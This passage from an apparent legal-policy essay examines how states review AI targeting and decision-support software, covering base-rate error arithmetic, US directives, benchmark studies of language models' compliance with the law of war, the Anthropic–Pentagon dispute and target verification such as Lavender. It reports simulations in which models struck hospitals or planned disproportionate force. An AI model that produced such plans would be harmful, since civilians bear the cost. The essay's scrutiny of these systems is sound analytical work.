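| Other people flagged | 980 | 998 |
| All flags | 2,780 | 1,178 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 65% | about 15% |

The model has the same error rates in both regions. The share of flags that are correct falls because there are far fewer fighters to find, while the number of other people it can wrongly flag hardly changes. If *p* is the proportion of fighters in the population, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). This share drops below one half when fewer than about 1.1% of the inhabitants are fighters.

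A supplier could describe this model accurately and still mislead a reviewer. If accuracy counts everyone the model classifies correctly, including the civilians it doesn't flag, it is 98.8% in the first region and 99.0% in the second, even though 85% of the flags in the second region are wrong. If the supplier tested the model on a sample in which half the people were fighters, it could also report that about 99% of flags were right. The reviewer therefore needs both error rates separately, along with an estimate of how common fighters are wherever the force will use the model.

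The law does not specify how accurate a flag must be before anyone can act on it. But attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a flag that is wrong 35% of the time leaves a great deal of doubt, as does one that is wrong 85% of the time. The natural condition of use is that a flag may start an inquiry into a person but may not by itself support a target nomination.

The condition also has to specify what the inquiry involves. Suppose that in the second region analysts check every flag, keep all 180 fighters and clear nine out of ten of the other people flagged. Even after this good check, about 100 of the 280 names left on the list would be wrong. An analyst who consulted the same phone records as the model would probably clear far fewer of the non-fighters. The reviewer should require evidence from a source that the model did not use, and more of it where fighters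 are rare.

The reviewer could also forbid the ministry from using the model to find individual targets where fighters make up less than a set share of the population. Because estimates of that share are rough in wartime, the limit should be well above 1.1%. Random checks on flagged people would show whether the 1% error rate still held outside the test data. The 16 points in the ICRC blog post include related thresholds, at which a force must switch a system off or send it back for review.

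### Approval, conditions and refusal

Unconditional approval suits a system that is lawful in every normal use. Most targeting models would probably receive conditional approval. Under Australia's guide to legal reviews, a reviewer can find a system "generally lawful" and list the points that commanders must consider when they use it. Buchan describes an armed, driverless vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it is reliable.

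For AI systems that the experts cannot show to be explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests stricter conditions, such as limiting them to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, or keeping them under direct human control at all times. Requiring human control adds little for decision-support software, because a person already makes the decision. A useful condition would specify, for example, which sources that person must consult, how many files one officer may handle in a shift, and what to record when rejecting a recommendation.

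The conditions set by a review must also reach the people who use the system. Buchan quotes guidance that reviewers should have these conditions written into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. At a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons, participants stressed that users and their legal advisers must know the conditions for which a system passed its review. Otherwise an adviser cannot tell whether a planned use falls within the approval or needs a new one.

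If no workable condition would make the system's use lawful, the reviewer should refuse approval. Under the ICRC's guide, each state decides whether a refusal binds the minister or serves as a recommendation. According to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted Article 36, a state's finding that a weapon is lawful is not binding internationally, so other states can still argue that its use broke the law.

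### Testing language models against the law

The model in the example answers yes or no, so testers can count its mistakes. A language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan of attack has no single error rate. Researchers have begun to test such models against the law of armed conflict, but their methods measure different things.

The simplest method is to test whether a model can pick out the right rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. In one question, an attack offers a significant military advantage and is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct option states that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can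 choose that answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a commander would have to. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the rules, but gives little evidence of how it would apply them.

Other researchers test whether models refuse unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that sought help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. This helps protect against users who openly seek unlawful help, but few officers phrase a request that way. An analyst is more likely to ask which of six buildings to strike first, without mentioning that one houses families.

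*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. It turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios, some with human shields or military objectives next to protected buildings, and had nine models draft a plan of action as the tactical commander. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to decide by majority vote whether each plan complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6's plans respected 92.0% of the legal constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.0%, while those of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, respected 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

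The three judges were also among the nine models tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models that used the checklists agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average, so a gap of three or four points between two leading models means little. The gap between 92% and 31% is far too large for judging errors to explain. The results also suggest that refusals are a poor guide to lawful advice, because GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower compliance score.

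Two other findings matter for a weapons review. Engineers often compress a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it can run on a laptop or in a vehicle. When Li and colleagues compressed the three small models from 16 bits per number to 4, the strongest compression they tested, the models' compliance scores fell by 23 to 24 points, in one case to 7.5%. A review of the full model would therefore not cover the compressed one. The researchers also replaced parts of the scenarios with contradictory reports. With 40% of the details altered, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict. This experiment measured tactics, not legality, but an officer who has to verify a target needs to know that the reports disagree.

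A model's choices can also worsen over a long exchange. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which one model played six rival countries for 14 turns. At least one strike on a purely civilian site, such as a hospital or refugee camp, occurred in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of the 30 options were strikes. The casualty figures are also rough estimates from past attacks. Because the models are now old, the percentages are weak evidence about any current system, but the rise in expected deaths is a reason for reviewers to test long sessions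 as well as single questions.

None of these experiments included a targeting platform with real intelligence and trained officers. A reviewer could use the results to reject a clearly unsuitable model or to decide what to test next. Approval would require tests of the exact version, instructions and data sources that the force intends to use.

### When a changed model needs a new review

Because Buchan's test for a "new" system is material change, he rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review. Australia has chosen continuous review for autonomous weapons, and its guide extends legal review from a system's inception through acquisition to its use in service. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes a similar scheme for autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Lawyers first tell the designers what the state's obligations are, then determine whether the system is lawful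 before anyone uses it in an armed conflict, and afterwards monitor whether it remains lawful in use.

The two positions overlap because Australia also uses the idea of material change. An internal rule that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom of information law requires a legal review of "new or materially modified" weapons, means and methods before they enter service, and requires staff to involve lawyers at every formal decision point. Australia adds monitoring for autonomous weapons, but its published commitment to lifelong review does not expressly cover decision-support software.

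The invented model shows why monitoring is necessary. If an update raised the share of non-fighters it wrongly flags from 1% to 2%, the model would still do the same job and the screen would look the same. But in the region where 2% of inhabitants are fighters, it would now flag 1,800 fighters and 1,960 others, so the share of correct flags would fall from 65% to 48%. Buchan would presumably call that a material change, but his test works only if someone keeps measuring the system between reviews.

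A full legal review of every update would be impractical, so a state could repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and return the model to the lawyers if the results cross a limit set in the original review. The state should always run these tests when it replaces the underlying language model, because scores vary widely between models.

Tests after updates would still not detect a change in how people use the software. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, which operators began using for targeting instead of video analysis after experimenting with it. They argue that such a shift can take a system outside its original assessment and require a new review. Update logs would not record the shift, so someone in the headquarters has to notice it and tell the reviewers.

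A change in the law can also require a review, even if the software stays the same. Buchan recommends that a state reassess existing systems when its international obligations change, and Norway's rules already require reviewers to consider obligations they expect to bind the country soon. If states conclude an agreement on AI-guided weapons, parties may have to reopen earlier approvals.

### Secrecy and reliance on other people's assessments

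States keep their reviews secret because the files describe what their weapons can and cannot do. The case for secrecy is particularly strong with models, since an opponent who knew the conditions in which a model failed could try to create them. But outsiders then cannot tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Buchan reports that secrecy leads to reviews of uneven intensity and to doubts about whether states carry them out rigorously.

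States can reveal their procedures without revealing their results. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, other parties may ask a state how it conducts its reviews. France has proposed that governments exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, and Australia has published its guide. The Lieber Institute notes that the ICRC's 2006 guide was long one of the few public resources on the subject. Its *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) found that states still differed widely on the substance and practice of reviews. For AI models, governments could at least publish what kinds of test they require and who must approve an update, which would reveal little about any particular system.

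Like any buyer of military equipment, a state that buys a model must review it for itself. The United Kingdom does so even for equipment that another state's armed forces already use. The seller may overstate the product's accuracy, and the buyer may combine it with other weapons or have different treaty obligations. Even an honest accuracy figure may not hold where the buyer uses the model. In the invented example, a state that tested the model where 2% of the inhabitants were fighters could honestly report that 65% of its flags were right, but a buyer that relied on this figure in the other region would be wrong about most of the people on its list.

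The buyer can still use the supplier's evidence, and will usually have to, because the supplier holds the training records and the earlier test results. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make proof of compliance a condition of purchase. The contract determines how much the supplier must hand over and whether it must announce updates in advance. A ministry that cannot get the supplier's evidence can run its own tests on local data, but it will know much less about where the model is likely to fail. Under Buchan's approach, the reviewer would then have to impose strict conditions or refuse the model.

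## United States rules for military AI that is not a weapon

Article 36 does not bind the United States, so the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War by the Trump administration) reviews new weapons only because its own policy requires it. That policy covers less than the treaty does and leaves out most software that finds or ranks targets.

### What American weapons reviews cover

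Buchan quotes the department's Law of War Manual, which describes a policy of reviewing "the acquisition of weapons or weapon systems". The department's directive on the law-of-war programme requires lawyers in each military service to review the weapons and weapon systems that the service intends to buy or modify. The policy does not cover other means or methods of warfare.

The Army's regulation on legal reviews defines a weapon system as a weapon and the components it needs to operate, and limits the term to components and technologies that directly injure people or damage property. In a strike planned with Maven, this definition covers the bomb but not the program that drew a yellow box around the building. The program would still easily qualify as a means of warfare under McClelland's test.

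The Army's definition does not consider how much officers rely on the software, so even a model that supplied every target in a campaign would fall outside it. The case for review is strongest for a program connected to a fire-control system, because a gun aimed by the program arguably cannot operate without it. Even then, an opponent of review could argue that the program itself injures nobody. Army lawyers may still examine targeting software, but a program manager who never sends it to them has not broken the review policy.

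Since 2011 the Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, which is a precedent for reviewing tools that are not weapons. It defines cyber capabilities as devices or software intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems, data or activities. Its lawyers therefore review code that may never hurt anyone, and they don't first have to decide whether it is a weapon. Under the Law of War Manual, some cyber capabilities are not weapons, and the services decide which ones need a review.

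This precedent is limited because the Air Force does not review software whose only purpose is to get into an adversary's system and collect data. Such software is closer to a targeting model than the code the Air Force does review. Still, the precedent shows that a service can add a category of software to its reviews by amending its own regulation, without a treaty or statute. No service appears to have done this for decision-support systems.

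### Directive 3000.09 and a model that nominates targets

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for weapons that have autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not a crew is on board or an operator controls them from a distance. It replaced a 2012 version. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator".

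Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that the phrase has no formal definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the last revision. Anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must get approval from a panel of senior officials unless the weapon is exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights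 Watch (2023) urged the department to limit the waivers, and observed that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

Suppose a model ranks buildings near a town by how likely they are to hold missiles and sends the list to an analyst. The model is not part of a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to it. If engineers install the same model in an armed drone to suggest targets to a remote pilot, who chooses among them, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment then apply, but the drone does not need the senior review. If the drone may attack whatever the model picks, it is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies.

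The model could make the same mistakes in all of these settings. Tightening the rules as the human role shrinks is reasonable, but this scheme relies heavily on the operator really making the choice. An officer who accepts a model's target nominations almost unread has still "selected" them, so the missile that hits them counts as semi-autonomous, and the directive does not require anyone to test the model whose output effectively determined the targets.

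Just Security describes a related problem with groups of targets. If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original decision to target the formation allows the swarm to hunt for individual tanks. The article adds that companies now offer AI agents that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and that it is unclear where these fall under the directive's definitions. It recommends that the Pentagon clarify both points when it next revises the directive.

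The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, and no revised version appears to have been published by early December. A new version would cover AI models used by intelligence analysts only if the Pentagon extended the directive beyond weapon systems.

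### Ethical principles, Responsible AI and testing

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI, and they apply to software that is not a weapon. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a model that nominates targets, "traceable" would mean that the staff understand its data and methods, and "governable" that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

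*Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the department's effort to put the principles into practice. In 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six tenets for this effort, which the department calls "Responsible AI". A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. It is doubtful that these texts bind anyone. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the tenets in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that "it's not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that its staff should follow them. GAO found that staff follow them unevenly.

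The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Department of Defense's AI Ethical Principles, so the principles have the force of a directive for those weapons. For a targeting model that is not part of a weapon, they remain broad goals in a memorandum, with no approval required before use.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees Responsible AI and reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the department's first joint AI centre, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", while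 supporters expect it to bring technology from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The main concern for legal review is that the office overseeing Responsible AI now answers to an official whose job is to deliver new technology quickly.

Testing rules are the most practical remaining safeguard. American law requires independent operational testing before major weapon programmes go into full production, and a Pentagon manual of December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. How much testing a targeting model gets depends partly on how the Pentagon buys it. A large programme may undergo formal trials with typical users, while a commercial language model that a command adds to an existing platform may get much less. Operational testers assess whether a system works for its users, not whether it is legal, but a legal reviewer would need the error rates they measure.

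Until June 2026, one American rule dealt directly with decision support in attacks. A framework issued with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security restricted the use of AI to estimate civilian harm before a strike, requiring rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's "and associated guidance". It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, and standard test methods within 120. The new policy could contain a similar rule, but the public may never learn of it if it is in the annex.

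| Rule | Reaches a model that only nominates targets? | Force | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review policy | No, under the Army's definition | Binding within the department | The department can change its own policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the model is part of a weapon system | Binding within the department | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review |
| 2020 ethical principles | Yes | Broad goals in a memorandum | Nobody needs a waiver; the Secretary can withdraw them |
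| Responsible AI guidance | Yes | Guidance, with tasks for particular offices | The department's leaders can redefine it |
| Testing rules | Depends on the programme | Partly statute, partly department rules | The department can waive its own rules; Congress controls the statutes |

### The January 2026 strategy

In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force, with new deadlines for development and measures of how each new AI capability affects the mission. One aim was to field the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also created a body that can waive non-statutory requirements when they slow AI projects. That power matters for targeting software because, apart from the testing statutes and the law of armed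 conflict, the department wrote almost every rule that could apply to such software.

According to GAO, the strategy describes Responsible AI as the use of models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it. The 2020 principles describe qualities of a system, such as whether people can trace how it reached a result, whereas the new description concerns the supplier's terms of use. A model could meet the new description and still put the wrong names on a list. The department has not withdrawn the principles, so a project officer could cite either them or the new description.

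Hegseth's main reason is competition. In a January speech at the rocket company SpaceX, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite behave as its users intend. He also complained that staffing and committee cycles last months or years. Trump's memorandum gives further reasons, including that rivals deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight and that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians.

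Another argument against supplier limits is that a commander cannot have a supplier switch off a program in the middle of an operation that depends on it. Trump's memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a model or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement that the government know about changes would also help legal reviewers, who need to know when to retest a model.

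Critics doubt that the law limits military AI as well as the strategy assumes. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, says Trump's memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The objection is especially strong for targeting models, because "any lawful use" limits the department only where the law contains a limit, and the Pentagon requires no legal review of a model that only nominates targets. The officer who approves a strike must still apply the general rules on attack, often without knowing the model's error rate.

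The emphasis on speed makes this worse because each new model probably needs fresh legal tests, as suggested by the wide gaps Li and colleagues found between language models. Thirty days is enough to rerun existing tests after a new release, but probably not enough to design tests for an untested use. A department that wanted both speed and legal assurance would have to write those tests in advance.

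### The dispute with Anthropic

The new policy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, a supplier. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January Hegseth ordered AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government's response in February and March went well beyond ending the contract. It labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", told federal agencies to stop dealing with it and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with it. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

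Anthropic sued and won the first final ruling on 27 August, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the measures "illegal and baseless". Lin held that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government, like any customer, may reject a seller's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the seller for insisting on them.

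Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the label, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the Washington court. That court does not hear appeals from California, so it did not overturn Lin's order. As of late September, Anthropic had a judgment against the wider campaign, but the label that the Washington court reviewed remained in force.

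Trump's June memorandum made it riskier for other suppliers to resist. It directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end the contracts and subcontracts of companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

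The dispute changed little for models that only nominate targets, because Anthropic's two limits did not cover that use. Central Command reportedly used Claude for target identification in Iran. A supplier's terms are a weak substitute for legal review because the company can rewrite them and may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network. But unlike the department's internal rules, Anthropic's terms could not be waived by the Pentagon on its own authority.

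### Bills in Congress

Congress could make some of these rules binding. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, on 10 June. Liang reports that its sections on autonomous weapons and military AI draw mostly on a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted them. These sections would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

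Under the committee's text, systems would also have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, step in and shut them down;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The record-keeping duty would matter most for a targeting model, because investigators could see why a building had appeared on a list. Whether it would apply depends on which systems the final text covers. A definition based on weapons would exclude Maven, as the Army's regulation does. The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, which would give reviewers evidence from real use that test ranges cannot supply. It assigns testing of covered systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

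The House version tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, so the two chambers had yet to agree on a text. That month the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

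The nuclear provisions show how easily legislation can miss decision support. The Senate committee's text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, so its text would still allow a model to propose targets.

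## Legal checks on each attack

The law regulates each attack separately, even when the attack relies on a model that was never reviewed before it entered service. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must verify the target, whether the information came from an informer, a drone operator or software that no lawyer has examined. This check usually takes place in a headquarters, often with a legal adviser present, and may be the last time anyone questions the target before the strike.

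### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no special protection, such as a hospital's, covers it. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and abandon the plan if the expected harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

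The duty to verify a target requires only "feasible" precautions. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that an army may consider a precaution's military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to its own troops or the chance that the target gets away. The ban on attacking civilians applies regardless of such disadvantages. For Wolf, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. One more drone flight over a fixed fuel depot takes an hour, so the army should normally make it, but the same delay before attacking a missile launcher that is about to fire could allow the missile to kill people.

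Verification has to establish that a building is a lawful target and that the building about to be struck is the one the staff intended. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

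### What the legal adviser does

Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers "available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". The article leaves a lot to each government and does not require a lawyer for every strike, or even in every headquarters. The ICRC regards the duty as customary law. The United States supports the principle and assigns judge advocates to its commands.

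For a planned strike, the staff build a target file over days or weeks. Under American doctrine, intelligence analysts first vet the target by checking the information behind it. The command then validates the target, which includes asking whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The file normally contains the target's military function and location, a summary of the intelligence, a proposed weapon and time, and an estimate of civilian harm. It also records a check against the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If a target appears suddenly, the legal adviser may have only a video feed and a few spoken sentences. Troops under fire often call in strikes without any lawyer involved.

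An adviser can ask anything the commander could ask. If the file lists a workshop as a rocket factory, the adviser might ask who saw the rockets and when, who works there at night, and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. The adviser can also recommend checking the site again before anyone approves the strike.

A commander may overrule the legal adviser, because Article 82 provides for advice but not a veto. In American practice, a commander who disagrees can go ahead unless the rules of engagement reserve the decision for a higher headquarters. The commander remains responsible for the attack, and the adviser can raise the matter with the legal office of the next command up. In coalitions, a government may give its senior representative a "red card", the power to keep its own aircraft out of a strike that breaks its national rules.

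### What a model changes in the target file

Suppose a model flags the workshop because trucks stop there at night. An analyst agrees with the flag and writes that the command "assesses" the site to be a rocket factory. That sentence looks like any other analyst's judgement, so the adviser reading it has no reason to ask about the model.

Even the military that carried out an attack may be unable to determine afterwards what role the software played. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, and it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. A legal adviser with a few minutes to review an attack is unlikely to do better unless staff label each model output as they add it to the file.

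With such labels, an adviser could put a different set of questions to the staff:

| Entry in the file | Ordinary question | Further question if a model supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Function of a building | Who saw military activity there, and when? | How old is the newest image or record the model used? |
| Membership of an armed group | Which sources name this person? | Which signs produced the score, and how often are people with that score civilians? |
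| Location | Did anyone see the person there? | Did the software locate the person or only a phone? |
| Civilians nearby | When did someone last check, and at what hour? | Can the model detect people who are indoors? |
| Summary of intercepted calls | Can the adviser read the originals? | What did the model leave out or translate? |

The question about signs matters because a model usually has to rely on proxies for membership of an armed group. Wolf notes that a uniform is also a proxy, but a reliable one in a war between regular armies. Signs reportedly used in Gaza, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, are much weaker, and software has to combine many of them.

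Wolf gives an invented example with ten such signs. Someone who shows all ten has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group, while someone who shows nine might have a probability of 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. A single contrary sign, such as being a woman in a group with almost no female members, could cut the figure to 0.1%. An adviser who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the model took the contrary sign into account. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives the example of a system that treats having attended the same school as a link to an enemy commander. A lawyer would reject that as a reason for an attack, but could do so only if it appeared in the file.

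A figure such as "90% confidence" needs the same scrutiny. It could be the model's own score, an analyst's estimate or a test result from another region where fighters were more common. The score also does not show how old the data is. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises reporting that the American strike on the school in Minab probably resulted from outdated intelligence.

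Armed forces may also use software for the part of the file that legally requires a value judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. An adviser can use a model's estimate of deaths as evidence, after asking how the model produced it, but should disregard any rating of the strike as "proportionate", because the commander must make that judgement.

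### Whether the duty covers the choice and testing of the tool

Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target begins before anyone approves it, because an error at any stage can put a civilian on the list. Most writing about verification concentrates on the person who gives the approval. Before that point, a military has to decide which group of people its forces may lawfully attack, whether analysts or software will sort the population, which signs the software will use and what score is high enough. In a system like the reported Israeli one, someone also has to find the person later, and the tracking software may follow a phone that now belongs to a cousin. Because Article 57 exists to protect civilians, Wolf reads its requirement to do "everything feasible" as including precautions at each of these stages.

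On this view, the force must first establish what share of the tool's proposed targets are wrong, because this determines which further precautions it must take. If 20 in 100 proposed targets are civilians, a slower method that halves the errors saves many lives, and the force will struggle to argue that it is infeasible. If only one in 100 is a civilian, halving the errors saves far fewer lives, and the delay may be reason enough to reject the method.

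Setting the score required for a target nomination involves a similar choice. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign, so a commander who insists on a full match will miss the other half. Accepting 90% of the signs catches more fighters but exposes more civilians to attack. An officer who approves names one at a time doesn't set this threshold. If the duty to verify covered only that officer's work, it would exclude the choice that perhaps affects civilians most.

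One textual objection to this argument is that Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who trains a model two years before a war does neither. The ICRC's commentary, as Wolf acknowledges, also draws its examples from checks on particular targets. But the objection hardly applies to a commander who adopts the software for a campaign and sets the score, since that is part of planning the attacks. The Yugoslavia committee's words about setting up an intelligence system also fit that commander. The duty is best read as covering the command's choice of software, its settings and its demand for test results, while the supplier's engineering is a matter for weapons review and procurement.

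In response to press reports, Israel has argued instead that the whole process counts and that its forces verify targets as they would without AI. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, whom Wolf cites, notes that an analyst could do the same sorting by hand, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. This is a good answer if the later check is independent and thorough. An ordinary check may still leave many errors when the tool makes a lot of them. Suppose a model proposes 100 targets, of which 20 are civilians, and officers catch half of the errors without rejecting any real target. Ten of the remaining 90 targets, or 11%, are still civilians. If the force first halves the model's errors, the same check leaves five civilians among 95 targets, or about 5%.

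Military cost is the most serious limit on Wolf's argument, and Wolf accepts it. A state can claim that a longer check or a higher score would carry too great a military cost, and nobody outside its headquarters can easily test that claim. A failure to measure errors at all would be much harder to excuse, since checking a few hundred names against independent evidence costs little compared with an air campaign. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must put more civilians on a list than people do, so the duty might also require an army to use a well-tested tool that makes fewer mistakes.

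### How officers reportedly checked Lavender's output

The most detailed public account of these choices, which is disputed, concerns the Israeli system Lavender. According to +972's April 2024 report, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were people who belonged to Hamas. That check is the kind of measurement Wolf calls for. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly.

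The check on each name was much weaker. Officers reportedly confirmed only that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Wolf treats this as a real additional check, since a person applies another criterion after the software. It can catch some women who were wrongly marked, but not men who were wrongly marked. According to Just Security, operators reportedly often treated the system's recommendations like human decisions, which would have removed the reason to look further.

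The Israeli military denies this account and denies using AI to identify militants. In 2024 it described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law. Neither side has published records showing how many minutes or sources go into a typical approval. Wolf therefore uses the report as an illustration without assuming it is accurate.

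### Time per target

Software can produce target nominations faster than a legal office can read them. CIGI reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If ten reviewers split 1,000 nominations and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have 14.4 minutes per file. If each worked an eight-hour shift instead, they would have 4.8 minutes per file. Spending an hour on each nomination would take 125 eight-hour shifts.

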